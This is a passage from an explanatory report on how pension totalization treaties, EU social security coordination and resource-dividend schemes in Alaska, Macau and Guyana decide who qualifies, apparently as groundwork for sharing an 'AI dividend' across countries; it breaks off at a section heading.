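Minimum periods vary widely between countries, and they change. Jackson and Cash give one year for Switzerland, 20 for Hungary and 25 for Japan. The figure for Japan was already out of date when published, because Japan had cut its minimum to 10 years in August 2017. An American with nine insured years in Japan now needs one more year from her American record to qualify, instead of the 16 she would have needed under the old rule.

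Totalization applies to only some of the benefits that contributions pay for. American treaties cover retirement, disability and survivors' benefits, but foreign years do not count towards Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. On the Romanian side, the Social Security Administration's *Totalization Agreement with Romania* limits the pension rules to the basic state pension, excluding occupational pensions and private savings.

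### Working out the pro-rata benefit

When a worker qualifies for a pension by combining periods of coverage in different countries, each country pays only a pro-rata benefit, the part of a full pension that matches the share of the worker's career spent in its system. The United States first calculates what the worker would have received after a whole career there, then pays a fraction of that amount.

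Jackson and Cash illustrate this with an imaginary worker, born in January 1951, who worked in the United States from 1980 to 1987 and also has insured years in Switzerland. Each year in the United States, the worker earned the maximum income that Social Security taxes, $25,900 in 1980 and $43,800 in 1987. Those eight years bring 32 credits, 8 short of the minimum, and the Swiss years count toward the missing 8. The worker applies in January 2017.

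| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare earnings with the national average wage | Average of the eight yearly ratios, from 2.07 in 1980 to 2.38 in 1987 | 2.287 |
| Imagine a whole American career | 2.287 times the average wage every year from age 22 to 61, adjusted for wage growth, without the five lowest years | $3,387,762 over 35 years |
| Find average monthly earnings | $3,387,762 divided by 420 months | $8,066 |
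| Apply the pension formula for 2013, when the worker reached 62 | 90% of the first $791, 32% of the next $3,977 and 15% of the remaining $3,298 | about $2,479 a month |
| Add cost-of-living increases | 1.5%, 1.7%, 0% and 0.3% | $2,566.60 a month |
| Take the American share | 32 credits out of the 140 in a 35-year career | $586.60 a month |

The Swiss years help the worker qualify for the American pension but do not affect its amount. It would be $586.60 whether the worker had spent two years in Switzerland or thirty, and Swiss wages are not part of the calculation. Switzerland calculates and pays a separate pension for the Swiss years.

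The agency invents a 35-year career and then discards most of it so that a high earner with few American working years doesn't receive help meant for low earners. The American formula favours people with low lifetime earnings by replacing 90% of the first slice of earnings and only 15% of the last. If the agency applied the ordinary formula to the eight real years and counted the other 27 as zero, this worker, who earned more than twice the average wage, would be treated as a low earner and get about $1,095 a month.

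Most treaty pensions are smaller than the one in the example. In another illustration, the Social Security Administration describes a worker who earned between $6,000 and $23,000 a year in the United States from 2008 to 2011. A whole career at that level would have paid $875.20 a month, so four years out of 35 pay $100. Claiming early, at 62, reduces the pension to $75.40.

In December 2019, 157,163 retired or disabled workers received American benefits that depended on a treaty, and the average was $248 a month. Nearly a quarter of them had worked in Japan. The money helps people who would otherwise get nothing from the United States, but it is too little to live on without another pension.

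### Two countries or twenty-seven

When American law combines a worker's records from different countries, it allows only two countries in any one calculation. Suppose someone has worked for three years in the United States, four in Germany and four in Italy, which makes eleven years, or 44 credits. The United States can add either the German or the Italian years to its own, but not both, so she has only 28 credits and gets no American pension, even though the United States has treaties with both countries and both belong to the European Union.

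In the European Union, Regulation (EC) No 883/2004 binds every member state, so 27 countries share one set of rules instead of negotiating hundreds of separate treaties. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), lists the regulation's main principles: people pay contributions in one country at a time, have the same rights and obligations as others insured there, and can count earlier periods of coverage in other countries when they claim a benefit. Member states still set their own pension ages, contribution rates and formulas.

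Under Article 52 of the regulation, a state that needs other countries' periods to award a pension makes two calculations:

- **Theoretical amount** = the pension it would pay if the worker had completed all her periods, in every member state, under its own law.
- **Pro-rata benefit** = theoretical amount × (periods in this state ÷ periods in all member states).

A worker might spend six years in Romania, fourteen in Italy and ten in Germany. Six years are too few to qualify for a Romanian pension, so Romania counts all thirty, which are enough. If thirty years of work in Romania would earn her a pension of €600 a month (an invented figure), Romania pays her 6/30 of that, or €120. Italy and Germany do the same calculation with their own pension formulas, using fractions of 14/30 and 10/30. If she qualifies under a country's own rules without counting years worked elsewhere, that country generally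 compares its ordinary pension with the pro-rata benefit and pays the higher.

The American fraction uses a standard career of 35 years as its denominator, while EU states use the total years the person was actually insured. Romania also uses the European method in its treaty with the United States. For the worker with eight American and twelve Romanian years, Romania would pay 12/20 of a twenty-year pension, and the United States would pay 8/35 of a 35-year one. Each country pays for its own years, using only the earnings on its own record.

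Under its treaty with the United States, Romania will count periods from a third country if a worker's American and Romanian periods together are not enough to qualify. The third country must have suitable treaties with both Romania and the United States. The United States does not count third-country periods.

EU governments have just finished revising the regulation, a revision the European Commission proposed in 2016. The Council of the EU's *Social security coordination* (2026) announced its adoption on 28 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU updates rules on cross-border social security* (2026), the changes concern unemployment, long-term care and family benefits, welfare for people who are not working, and the rules for posted workers and people who work in several states. They do not cover old-age pensions, so the formula above stays the same. Most of the changes will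 apply only 24 months after publication, as Deloitte's *EU provisionally agrees updated social security coordination rules for mobile workers* (2026) explains.

### Payment in another country

A worker who qualifies for a pension may still not receive it if the paying country stops payments to people who leave. A benefit is exportable if the country still pays it when the recipient lives abroad.

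The retired nurse from Ohio can collect her pension in Lisbon because the United States pays its own citizens almost anywhere, though the Treasury does not send payments to Cuba or North Korea. Foreigners generally lose their payments after six months outside the United States unless they fall under an exception. The most common exception covers citizens of countries whose own systems pay Americans abroad without restriction. A foreign spouse who claims on the worker's record must usually also have lived with the worker in the United States for five years.

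Treaties remove many of these conditions. Under most of them, the United States pays anyone who lives in the partner country, including citizens of other countries and foreign spouses who never lived in America. The treaties with Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland help only citizens of the two countries, refugees and stateless people.

The right to payment abroad has limits even under a treaty. Romania's treaty with the United States covers people who live in either country, so a pensioner who moves to a third country has to rely on that country's treaties or on the ordinary rules. Romania also does not pay its special non-contributory benefits abroad.

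### The end of the Windfall Elimination Provision

Until recently, some people who had earned 40 American credits, and so needed no treaty to qualify, lost part of their American pension if they also had a foreign one. The American formula treats someone who worked ten years in Chicago and thirty in London as a low earner, because it counts the British years as zeros. In 1983, Congress decided that such people were getting a windfall and passed the Windfall Elimination Provision to remove it. The same rule applied to American teachers, police officers and others with pensions from jobs outside Social Security.

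The Windfall Elimination Provision cut the 90% rate on the first slice of earnings to as little as 40%. For people who became eligible in 2023, the largest cut was $557.50 a month. The cut could not exceed half of the other pension, and people with 30 years of substantial American earnings were exempt. According to Jackson's *Repeal of the Windfall Elimination Provision* (2025), the provision also did not apply to treaty pensions or to people whose foreign pension was based on residence rather than work.

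President Biden signed the repeal on 5 January 2025, and it applies to benefits from January 2024 onwards. Jackson gives the example of a British woman who worked for most of her life in Britain and then for ten years in the United States. She had earned a Social Security benefit of $1,500 a month but received only $1,200 because she also had a British pension of about $600. Since the repeal she gets the full $1,500, so her two pensions together come to about $2,100 instead of $1,800.

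The repeal did nothing for people with fewer than 40 credits, and it leaves a large jump in benefits at the fortieth. Take a worker who turned 62 in 2014 and earned the average American wage in every year she worked in the United States. With 39 credits and a treaty, the pro-rata formula gives her about $461 a month at full retirement age, before later increases. With 40 credits, the ordinary formula gives her about $811, so one more credit can now add about $350 a month for life. The old provision would have cut the $811 to about $403, close to the treaty amount, if her foreign pension was large enough.

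Critics had good reason to dislike the old provision, because few people understood it and it took a larger share from low earners than from high earners. Members of Congress had proposed a gentler alternative, close to a pro-rata benefit, which would calculate a pension on all of a person's earnings and then pay the share that came from work under Social Security. The Congressional Research Service notes that American employers have reported the necessary figures since 1978. But the Social Security Administration would have needed another source for wages earned abroad. Congress repealed the provision entirely, at an estimated cost of $198 billion over about a decade, most of which goes to retired American public employees.

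### Each country pays for its own years

In the Swiss example, the $586.60 comes from the trust funds that hold American workers' contributions. The Social Security Administration pays all its treaty pensions from these funds, and each partner country pays its own pensions. The credits stay on the record of the country where the worker earned them, and neither government pays or bills the other.

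The treaties cost each government money because it gives up contributions from workers on temporary postings and pays small pensions to people whose contributions it would otherwise have kept. In December 2019, the United States was paying about $53 million a month in pensions that depended on a treaty, including payments to families.

EU law makes one small exception to the principle: when a worker has spent less than a year in a member state and earned no pension there, the other states count those months in their own calculations and in effect pay for them. Otherwise, a government pays only for the years a person belonged to its own system. It can tell voters that it is not paying for another country's pensioners, and the two countries never have to agree on how much one owes the other. The farmer in Malawi has no years in the American system, so she would receive nothing under a treaty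 built on this principle.

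## Whom do the pension treaties leave out, and why?

Most people who move between countries have no pension treaty to rely on. *Status and Progress in Cross-Border Portability of Social Security Benefits* (Holzmann and Wels, 2018) estimates that in 2013 only 23.3% of the world's migrants lived in a country that had such a treaty with their country of origin. Treaties covered 76% of migrants from rich OECD countries, but less than 3% of migrants from low-income countries.

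### Four groups of migrants

Holzmann and Wels divided about 252 million migrants into four groups. The totals include children and other people who do not work.

| Group | Share in 2013 | People | Position in the host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants with a treaty | 23.3% | 59 million | Years in both countries can count towards a pension |
| Legal migrants with access to social security but no treaty | 53.2% | 134 million | The host country's law alone decides whether they qualify and whether it pays them abroad |
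| Legal migrants without access | 9.4% | 24 million | They pay no contributions and earn no pension |
| Undocumented migrants | 14.0% | 35 million | They earn no rights |

People in the second group can lose a lot of money. The Indian engineer in Seattle is one of them, because the United States has no pension treaty in force with India. If he earns $100,000 a year and goes home after six years, he and his employer will have paid about $74,000 in Social Security tax. He will have 24 of the 40 credits he needs, and his working years in India will not count toward the other 16, so he will get no American pension.

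Legal migrants without access to a pension scheme at least lose no contributions. Nearly all of them live in the Middle East and North Africa, especially in the Gulf states, where employers cover work injuries and basic health care. Surveys suggest that many of these workers prefer higher cash wages and their own savings to a compulsory pension scheme, though savings, unlike a lifelong pension, can run out.

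### How far to trust the estimates

For each pair of countries, Holzmann and Wels used World Bank tables to find how many people had moved from one to the other. They then checked the records of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, for a treaty between the two. If there was one, they counted every legal migrant between those countries as covered.

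Official statistics miss many undocumented migrants, so Holzmann and Wels estimated their number. They assumed, for example, that official counts miss 80% of undocumented migrants in the United States and 20% in other rich countries, and they adjusted their assumptions where country studies had better figures.

The method probably overstates how many people the treaties help. It counts a treaty with few benefits as much as a generous one, and it counts a legal migrant as covered even if her employer pays her in cash and makes no contributions. *Improving Social Insurance for Migrants* (Jain, Testaverde and colleagues, 2025) reports that such informal work is common among Albanians. Albania has 16 treaties and is negotiating 17 more, but 30–40% of Albanian migrants in Greece and Italy work informally, so they have no contributions for a treaty to protect. Returning to Albania does not solve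 the problem, because 72% of elderly returnees do not qualify for its social pension.

However, the estimates count only people living abroad at one moment, so they leave out people who have already gone home with pension rights from a treaty country.

The figures are also old, and the numbers of migrants and treaties have grown since. IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 304 million migrants in mid-2024. The ILO's guide for policymakers, *Extending social protection to migrant workers, refugees and their families* (2021), reports about 660 social security agreements worldwide by 2021. More recent work mostly counts treaties and laws instead of the people they cover.

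Still, the share of migrants with a treaty has probably not changed sharply since 2013. It rose by only 1.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2013, despite dozens of new treaties. To reach 30% by 2024, treaties would have had to cover about 32 million more people than in 2013, roughly twice the increase of the previous 13 years. "About a quarter" is therefore a reasonable guess for today, but 23.3% is not a current figure. The estimate for undocumented migrants is the least reliable, because it rests on rough assumptions and Holzmann and Wels warn that the decline in this figure may have reversed after 2015.

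The gap in coverage between migrants from rich and poor countries is too large for these problems to explain. In 2013 treaties covered 25 million of the 33 million migrants from rich OECD countries. They covered only 2 million of the 76 million migrants from countries classed as low-income in 2005, such as Bangladesh and Kenya.

### How treaties work for Turks and Moroccans

Even where a treaty exists, it may work badly, so the World Bank sponsored studies of Turkey's treaties with Austria and Germany and Morocco's treaties with Belgium and France. All four date from the 1960s, when the European countries were recruiting workers. *Do bilateral social security agreements deliver on the portability of pensions* (Holzmann 2016) summarises the results.

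The researchers planned to measure each treaty with the same statistics, but the data were too sparse and too hard to compare. They relied instead on legal texts, country profiles and confidential interviews with officials and migrants' organisations. The interviews did not suggest that many people fail to claim their pensions. However, nobody checked this against insurance records, and people who have never heard of their rights are unlikely to complain to a migrants' organisation.

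On the whole, the treaties treat individual workers fairly. They add up insured periods and pay pensions abroad in full. The main complaint is about the top-ups that all four European countries pay to pensioners with low incomes. In January 2016, a retired couple in Vienna with a pension of €470 a month could receive another €854 from Austria. If they moved back to Turkey, they would keep the pension but lose the top-up. A third or more of pensioners with Turkish or Moroccan backgrounds get top-ups, compared with about 10–15% of native pensioners, so many of them have a strong reason not to go home.

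European governments refuse to export the top-ups because nobody earns them through contributions, and because Turkey and Morocco have no similar benefit to offer in return. An AI dividend would face the same objection.

Child benefits caused more trouble. Austria cancelled its whole treaty with Turkey in 1996, arguing that parents were misusing the benefit and that it could not check how many children they had. The 2000 replacement was almost identical but left out child benefits. Germany still pays child benefits for children living in Turkey, but only about a tenth of what it pays for children in Germany.

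It is less clear whether the treaties are fair to both treasuries. General taxes fund up to a third of pension spending in the European countries, so a pension sent to Morocco is partly funded by European taxpayers. But migrants in low-paid jobs may die earlier and collect less. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out. Tax rules complicate the question further, since Austria does not tax the pensions it sends to Turkey and Turkey does not tax pensions at all.

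Health care produces more disputes because one government has to bill the other. If a retiree in Turkey has only a German pension, Germany reimburses Turkey for his treatment at a flat rate. If he also has a Turkish pension, however small, Turkey pays for all of it. Austrian officials once noticed that Turkey's bills to Austria used a higher allowance for family members than its bills to Germany, and they negotiated it down. Pensions mostly avoid such disputes because each country pays only for the years a person worked there.

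Administrative delays are worst where records are on paper. Austria and Germany can give preliminary approval within days to an applicant who worked only in Europe. If he also worked in Turkey or Morocco, officials there may have to assemble his record from paper files, and uncertain names and birth dates slow them further. The process can take many months, and he may never receive the pension for the time he spent waiting. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay have cut the time from months to days by exchanging records electronically under a regional treaty.

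Holzmann concludes that the four treaties broadly work, which is good evidence that a rich and a poorer country can run such an arrangement for half a century. It is weaker evidence about newer treaties, because these four connect countries with large, long-established migrant communities and working pension systems.

### Why rich countries leave the gaps open

A country that employs migrants can save money by not having a treaty. It keeps the contributions of workers who leave too early to qualify for a pension, and their home country may have to support them in old age.

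Two rich countries can both gain by giving this up, because each has workers in the other. Their companies also want to stop paying contributions twice when they post staff abroad. Between a rich and a poor country, most workers move in one direction, so one country would pay most of the new pensions. The workers who would benefit have little political influence because there are far fewer of them than people who never move.

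In 2015 the United States had 25 pension treaties, including only one with an emerging economy, Chile. Japan had 15, and its only treaty with an emerging economy was with Brazil. European countries have signed more widely, partly for historical reasons. Austria, Belgium, France and Germany used treaties to compete for workers in the 1960s, and France also has treaties with former colonies such as Benin, Mali and Niger. A rich country will evidently sign with a poorer one when it badly wants workers from there or the two have old ties.

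The partner also needs a suitable pension system. The US Social Security Act allows agreements only with countries whose system applies generally and pays regular pensions or something of equal value. A practical reason for this is that if few people at home pay into a pension scheme, a returning migrant will have few insured years to add to her foreign ones. Holzmann and Wels therefore think a treaty makes sense only if the sending country has a scheme that works well and sends enough migrants to justify negotiating.

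This condition is reasonable for a treaty, but it excludes the countries whose people have the least protection. A cleaner from a country without a pension scheme may pay the same contributions in Chicago as a banker from Zurich, but only the banker can use a treaty to qualify for a US pension after a short American career.

### The United States and Mexico

Mexico's exclusion is harder to explain, because Mexico sends the United States a great many workers and Canada, another rich country, accepts its pension system. Canada's social security agreement with Mexico has been in force since 1 May 1996. It gives Mexican workers equal treatment and makes their contributory pensions portable, according to *Migrant access to social protection under Bilateral Labour Agreements* (van Panhuys, Kazi-Aoul and Binette, 2017).

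By contrast, the agreement that Mexico signed with the United States in 2004 still has no effective date. Holzmann described it in 2016 as drafted but not yet signed, and Jackson and Cash listed it as pending in 2018.

Cost is a plausible reason for the delay. At the 2019 average of $248 a month for a treaty pension, every 100,000 additional pensioners would cost about $300 million a year, nearly half of what the United States was then paying under all its treaties. The total is hard to forecast because it depends on how many Mexicans have between 6 and 39 American credits and enough insured years in Mexico to make up the shortfall.

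Critics can fairly say that American taxpayers should know the cost before they accept it. But each of these pensioners would have earned the money by working in the United States for at least a year and a half and paying the same tax as an American colleague. Under the pro-rata formula, they would receive benefits only for those years.

Canada's experience also shows that a pension treaty can leave gaps in workers' protection. Mexican farm workers on Canada's seasonal programme can take their pensions home, but they cannot collect unemployment benefit, even though they pay into the employment insurance scheme. The benefit requires them to be in Canada and available for work, and they must leave after at most eight months. They can claim maternity and parental benefits from abroad, but only after 600 insured hours, which many do not reach.

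### India's search for treaties

India has had more success signing pension treaties with European countries than with the United States. Its treaties with France, Belgium, Germany, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Denmark took effect between 2008 and 2011, and others have followed, including one with Japan that the ILO guide describes. Holzmann and Wels call India, Turkey and South Korea the three emerging "powerhouses" in this field.

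Even so, in 2013 treaties covered only about 160,000 of the 39 million migrants from South Asia, or 0.4%. Most of the others had gone to countries that had no treaty with their own. India's treaties, for example, help a software company that posts engineers to Munich but don't help a builder in Dubai. Nearly a third of South Asian migrants, mainly in the Gulf, had no access to social security where they lived.

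India may be in a stronger position to negotiate agreements with rich countries because more of its people now have social security. Rajora reports in *Social protection cover in India rises to over 64% in 2025* that the share of Indians with at least one social security benefit rose from 19% in 2015 to 64.3%, or roughly 950 million people, in 2025. However, any single benefit counts towards that figure, so it can include people who have none of the insured pension years that a treaty adds together.

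Of the 120 countries covered by the ILO review, 17 had set up their own schemes for citizens who work abroad. The Philippines requires its overseas workers to join a welfare fund and pay a membership contribution every two years. In return, the fund offers disability and death benefits, legal help, loans and travel home in an emergency, as Jain and colleagues describe. This help is valuable and does not depend on another government's consent, but it does not give workers a pension from the country where they spent their careers.

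### What the international conventions require

The ILO has long tried to replace this patchwork with common rules. Under its Convention 118, from 1962, a country chooses one or more of nine branches of social security, such as old-age pensions or sickness benefits. In those branches, it must treat citizens of other ratifying countries the same as its own. The convention also deals with paying benefits abroad.

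Convention 157, from 1982, is more ambitious, applying to all nine branches of social security and to both contributory and non-contributory schemes, according to Social Protection and Human Rights' *Maintenance of Social Security Rights Convention, 1982 (No. 157)*. Workers should keep the benefits they have already earned and the periods they have built up towards a benefit. Governments are meant to achieve this largely through treaties with one another, so those that ratify the convention still have to negotiate.

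By October 2021, 38 countries had ratified Convention 118, but only 4 had ratified Convention 157, the same number as in November 2008. Gulf Migration's *Convention concerning the Establishment of an International System* lists none of the six Gulf monarchies as a party to Convention 157. By contrast, 121 countries have ratified a 1925 convention on equal compensation for accidents at work. Governments seem much more willing to promise equal treatment after an accident than to coordinate every kind of benefit across borders.

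A country can treat foreigners equally without ratifying a treaty. Van Panhuys and colleagues reviewed the laws and treaties of 120 countries for the ILO and found that 70 grant foreigners equal treatment in contributory schemes, including 17 of the 18 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Australia, Canada, South Korea and the United States do not guarantee it in their domestic laws and have not ratified Convention 118, but they are among the countries with the most treaties. They tend to grant these rights to one partner country at a time, so a migrant's protection depends on what her own government has been able to negotiate.

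The same review found that 26 of the 120 countries had no bilateral social security agreement and 14 had no agreement of any kind, while 12 had more than 20 bilateral agreements each. The researchers looked at what is written in laws and treaties and did not check whether governments carry them out. They add that undocumented migrants almost never benefit from the agreements.

Migration Data Portal (2024) uses a stricter measure and finds that only 32% of the countries it assessed give all migrants the same access to social protection as citizens. It also finds that countries with higher public health spending are more likely to have portability agreements. Wealth may explain both the spending and the agreements, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence.

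### What a country has to offer

Reciprocity means that each country does for the other's workers what the other does for its own. This is fair between France and Germany, but Malawi can offer an American company little relief from double contributions if the company posts nobody there. The ILO guide acknowledges that reciprocity can limit agreements between countries whose systems are at different stages of development, and that richer countries may have more power in the negotiations. Refugees have a particular problem, because they cannot count on their own government to negotiate for them.

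A rich country can also act alone. Germany used to pay only 70% of a pension to some people in countries it had no treaty with, such as a Turkish retiree living in South Africa. It abolished the reduction in October 2013 without asking those countries for anything in return. The change cost little because it affected few people. Holzmann and Wels suggest that more rich countries make their benefits fully portable in this way. This would help migrants from countries with no pension system, but the paying country would bear the cost without getting a matching benefit for its own citizens abroad.

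An AI agreement built on reciprocity would probably start with the countries that already have the most pension treaties. The United States could offer British residents a share of its AI dividend in exchange for a share of Britain's, and both governments could show their voters a gain. Malawi has no comparable dividend to exchange. Poorer countries can use reciprocity among themselves, as in the ILO guide's example of a social security agreement between Malawi and Zambia, but neither of those countries has large AI profits to share.

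## Who qualifies for a dividend from a shared resource?

A government that shares out income from an oil field or a casino has no contribution records to go by, so it needs another way to decide who gets the money. Alaska pays people who live there and intend to stay. Guyana pays adult citizens. Macau, the Chinese gambling city, pays holders of its resident identity cards, and since 2025 it has also counted the days they spend in the city. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe in North Carolina, pays its enrolled members, who must descend from someone on a list from the 1920s.

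### Alaska's first plan

Alaska's oil wealth comes mainly from a large field discovered in 1967 on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay. The state's budget was $124 million in 1969. In fiscal year 1981, the state received $3.7 billion from oil, more than $13,000 for each adult. Because the oil would run out, Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of its mineral income into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

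In 1980 Alaska's legislature voted to pay part of the earnings to residents aged 18 or over. Each would get $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so a one-year resident would receive $50 and someone who had lived there since statehood would receive $1,050. This was a form of residence accrual, in which people earn part of a benefit for each year they live in a place. But the plan also rewarded people for living in Alaska during the two decades before the dividend existed.

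A couple named Zobel, who had lived in Alaska since 1978, sued the state over its dividend plan. The trial court ruled for them, but the Alaska Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. The U.S. Supreme Court halted the payments while it considered the case, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine justices found the plan unconstitutional.

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. In the most lenient version of the test, a state may treat people differently if this rationally serves a legitimate purpose. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, concluded that the plan failed even this test. Alaska had defended it on three grounds:

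- It would encourage people to stay in Alaska. Burger replied that a reward for the years before 1980 could not change where anyone had lived in those years. Newcomers also seemed more likely to leave, so a state that wanted to keep people would pay them more, not less.
- It would encourage careful management of the fund. Alaska feared that if residents expected to share equally with a much larger future population, they would press for risky investments and fast drilling while they were still few. Burger answered that this gave no reason to pay people for the years before 1980.
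- It would reward residents for their past contributions to the state. Burger ruled that this was not a legitimate purpose at all. A state that could set dividends by length of residence might also set taxes, university fees or access to government jobs that way, and so divide its citizens into permanent classes.

Burger's opinion also quotes a state legislator who was tired of hearing people disparage newcomers, since Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without them.

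Justice William Brennan, joined by three colleagues, doubted that Alaska could base dividends on length of residence, even if it counted only future years. If every state did this, people would lose their seniority when they moved, and Americans would become less willing to move. Totalization treaties solve this problem for pensions by combining the years a worker has built up in different countries, but no other state had a dividend program whose years Alaska could combine with its own.

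Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted against the plan but thought a state could reward contributions, for example by paying volunteers according to their years of service. She objected that the plan gave people who moved to Alaska a lower status than existing residents, and that length of residence was a poor measure of a person's contribution.

William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, thought the early residents had earned some recognition. Before the oil money came, a small population had paid for roads, schools and police in a huge, cold territory. He also noted that a yearly cheque would attract people to Alaska, so it hardly interfered with their freedom to move there.

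Rehnquist was right about the hardship, but O'Connor's objection about measurement is hard to answer. An engineer who arrived in 1975 to build the pipeline would have received less than a neighbour who had lived there since 1959 without making any particular contribution. A fund that paid people for contributing to AI would also have difficulty measuring their contributions.

The Court left open whether Alaska could have rewarded only the years after 1980. The state switched to equal payments instead.

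### Alaska's rule today

To receive Alaska's 2026 dividend, a person must have been a resident for all of 2025 and must intend, when applying, to stay indefinitely. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state divides the available money equally among eligible applicants. Children receive a full share if an eligible adult sponsors them. Everyone has to apply between January and March, and the division rejects most late applications.

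Residents may spend up to 180 days a year outside Alaska for any reason without losing eligibility, but longer absences must be for a reason listed in the law. The division's *Absence Guidelines* list full-time study, active military service, medical treatment, care for a dying relative, work in the US Congress, the Peace Corps and training with the US Olympic team. Someone settling a close relative's estate may be away for up to 220 days. In most of these cases, an eligible resident's spouse and dependent children may go too.

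Alaska allows students to be away for the time they spend studying, plus 120 days for other purposes. Service members may add 180 days to their excused absence, and most other people with an excused absence may add 45. A student in Oregon can therefore be away from Alaska all year and still get the full dividend, while a carpenter who takes a seven-month job in Seattle does not qualify.

People with excused absences must also keep up their connection to the state:

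- They must spend at least 72 consecutive hours in Alaska at some time during the two years before the dividend year.
- If they have been away for more than 180 days in each of five consecutive years, the division presumes that they have moved. They can challenge this only with clear and convincing evidence that they spent at least 30 days in Alaska during that time and are still residents.
- They lose the dividend if they establish residence elsewhere, for instance by registering to vote there.

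The division asks for boarding passes or hotel receipts as proof of travel, because a flight itinerary shows only that someone booked a trip. For a baby who travelled on a parent's lap, it accepts a note saying so on the parent's boarding pass.

Alaska also excludes anyone who was sentenced for a felony during the qualifying year or spent any part of that year in prison for one. The division's *Eligibility Requirements* extend this to people in prison for a misdemeanour if they have an earlier felony conviction or at least two earlier misdemeanours since 1997. This is odd if the dividend is a resident's share of public property, because prisoners in Alaska are still in the state, and it does not normally confiscate their houses or company shares.

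Foreigners can receive the dividend if they were permanent or conditional residents, refugees or people granted asylum before the qualifying year began. Others generally cannot, however long they have worked in Alaska, although the division may accept people who have already applied for permanent status. The Indian engineer in Seattle would probably get nothing if he moved to Anchorage on a temporary work visa.

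### A soldier who left too soon

Richard Heller, a soldier, arrived at an Alaskan base in June 2005. He registered to vote, got an Alaskan driving licence and changed his military records to show Alaska as his home. After 59 days the army sent him to Iraq, where he stayed for 16 months. Alaska refused him the 2007 dividend because people must be residents for six consecutive months before they can claim an excused absence.

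The Alaska Supreme Court agreed with the state in *Heller v. State of Alaska, Department of Revenue* (2013). It saw the six-month requirement as a way to check that someone really meant to settle, not a penalty for newcomers like the one in Alaska's first plan. The majority thought the check was necessary because the dividend is a "highly portable" cash payment. Newcomers also give up nothing by claiming it, whereas someone who registers to vote in Alaska gives up a vote elsewhere.

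Two justices disagreed. Because nobody doubted that Heller intended to stay, they considered him already a resident and thought the state was treating him worse than other residents because he was new. They preferred to let officials judge each case from evidence such as tax, school and voting records.

The dissent also recalls a state lawyer telling legislators in 1998 that the list of excused absences should be separate from the definition of a resident. That way, the lawyer said, officials could tell missionaries abroad that they might well be Alaskans but would get no dividend, because missionary work was not on the list.

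The dissenters' approach would have been fairer to Heller, but it would require officials to investigate far more people. A fixed number of days is easier to check and harder to dispute, but it will exclude some people who plainly belong.

### Macau starts to count days

Macau has made yearly payments since 2008. Permanent residents get 10,000 patacas (about $1,250) and non-permanent residents 6,000 (about $750). Most people who move there become permanent residents after seven years, so Macau pays more to longer-term residents, as Alaska tried to do.

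Until 2024, Macau's government paid every holder of a resident card, regardless of age, nationality or where they lived (Wong, 2026, *2026 cash handouts to start on July 1*). In its last year, this rule covered 753,000 people, and the government sent 162,000 of the payments, more than one in five, outside Macau.

*Gov't enforces restrictions on cash handouts to exclude some not living in Macau* (Marques, 2025) describes a public outcry over this use of public money. Critics wanted payments only for people who lived in Macau full time. The government held no formal consultation but said it had listened to local associations, the press and social media. Starting with the 2025 payment, it required recipients to have spent at least 183 days in Macau the previous year. Alaska's requirement is almost the same, since its limit of 180 days away means at least 185 days at home.

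People under 22 don't have to meet the requirement if one of their parents qualifies for the payment, and neither do people who receive certain disability benefits. Others can apply to have time away counted as time in Macau if they were:

- studying for a recognised higher-education degree;
- in hospital;
- living in mainland China, if they are at least 65 or have health reasons;
- working for an employer registered with Macau's Social Security Fund;
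- working to support relatives in Macau or, since 2026, in Hengqin, a neighbouring mainland district that Macau helps to run;
- performing official duties;
- living, working or studying in Hengqin;
- working in one of nine mainland cities in the surrounding Greater Bay Area.

The Macao SAR Government's *The Executive Council completed the discussion on the draft Administrative Regulation* sets out the rule and the original version of this list. Under another notice, *Wealth Partaking Scheme 2025*, people who were absent have until the end of 2028 to apply for the 2025 payment.

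André Cheong, the government's spokesman, argued that the payments had always been meant to help people cope with the cost of living in Macau, where rents and prices had risen during the casino boom, and that people abroad face different conditions. The government would spend the savings on residents in greater need. Cheong declined to estimate how many people would lose their payments. Ending all 162,000 payments sent abroad would have saved about 1.6 billion patacas, or $200 million, if each had been for 10,000 patacas, but some recipients will still qualify through the exceptions.

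The cost-of-living argument is reasonable, but it does not explain the exceptions. Someone who works in Guangzhou can get the money without paying Macau rents, while someone who works in Hong Kong, which is at least as expensive as Macau, must qualify under a different exception. The exceptions are partly a tool of regional policy, since Cheong said that the government wants young people to work in the mainland cities and already gives them a monthly subsidy to do so.

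The timing was also unfair to people who might have spent more days in Macau in 2024 if they had known about the regulation, which the government did not publish until May 2025.

### Guyana pays citizens who turn up

Guyana, a South American country with a new oil industry, gives each adult citizen GY$100,000, or about $480. The first grant, in late 2024, reached more than 600,000 people. In *Online portal for Govt's $100,000 Cash Grant now live*, Guyana's Department of Public Information lists the conditions for the second, in 2026. Recipients must have been at least 18 on 28 February 2026, have a valid identity card or passport, have an account in their own name at a Guyanese bank, and be in Guyana when they register.

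Guyanese people do not have to live in Guyana to qualify for its cash grants. Before the first grant, Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo confirmed that those abroad could receive the money if they came home to register, as Chabrol (2024) reports in *Overseas-based Guyanese eligible for cash grants if in Guyana*. Jagdeo refused to let them authorise someone else to collect it. He expected that otherwise someone would go around Brooklyn or Queens, which have large Guyanese communities in New York City, and collect a thousand signatures.

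The condition guards against this kind of fraud, but it also determines which emigrants benefit. A return flight from New York can easily cost more than the grant, so few people will make the trip just for the money. The grant will go to those who visit their families anyway, and a cleaner in London who cannot afford the fare will miss out. The condition also favours emigrants who happen to be home while registration is open over those who visit a few months later.

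Needing a bank account may be a greater obstacle for poor people inside the country. In 2024 the government paid most people by cheque. For the second grant, it persuaded banks to make accounts easier to open. It also sent staff to help people in remote communities.

### Membership in the Eastern Band

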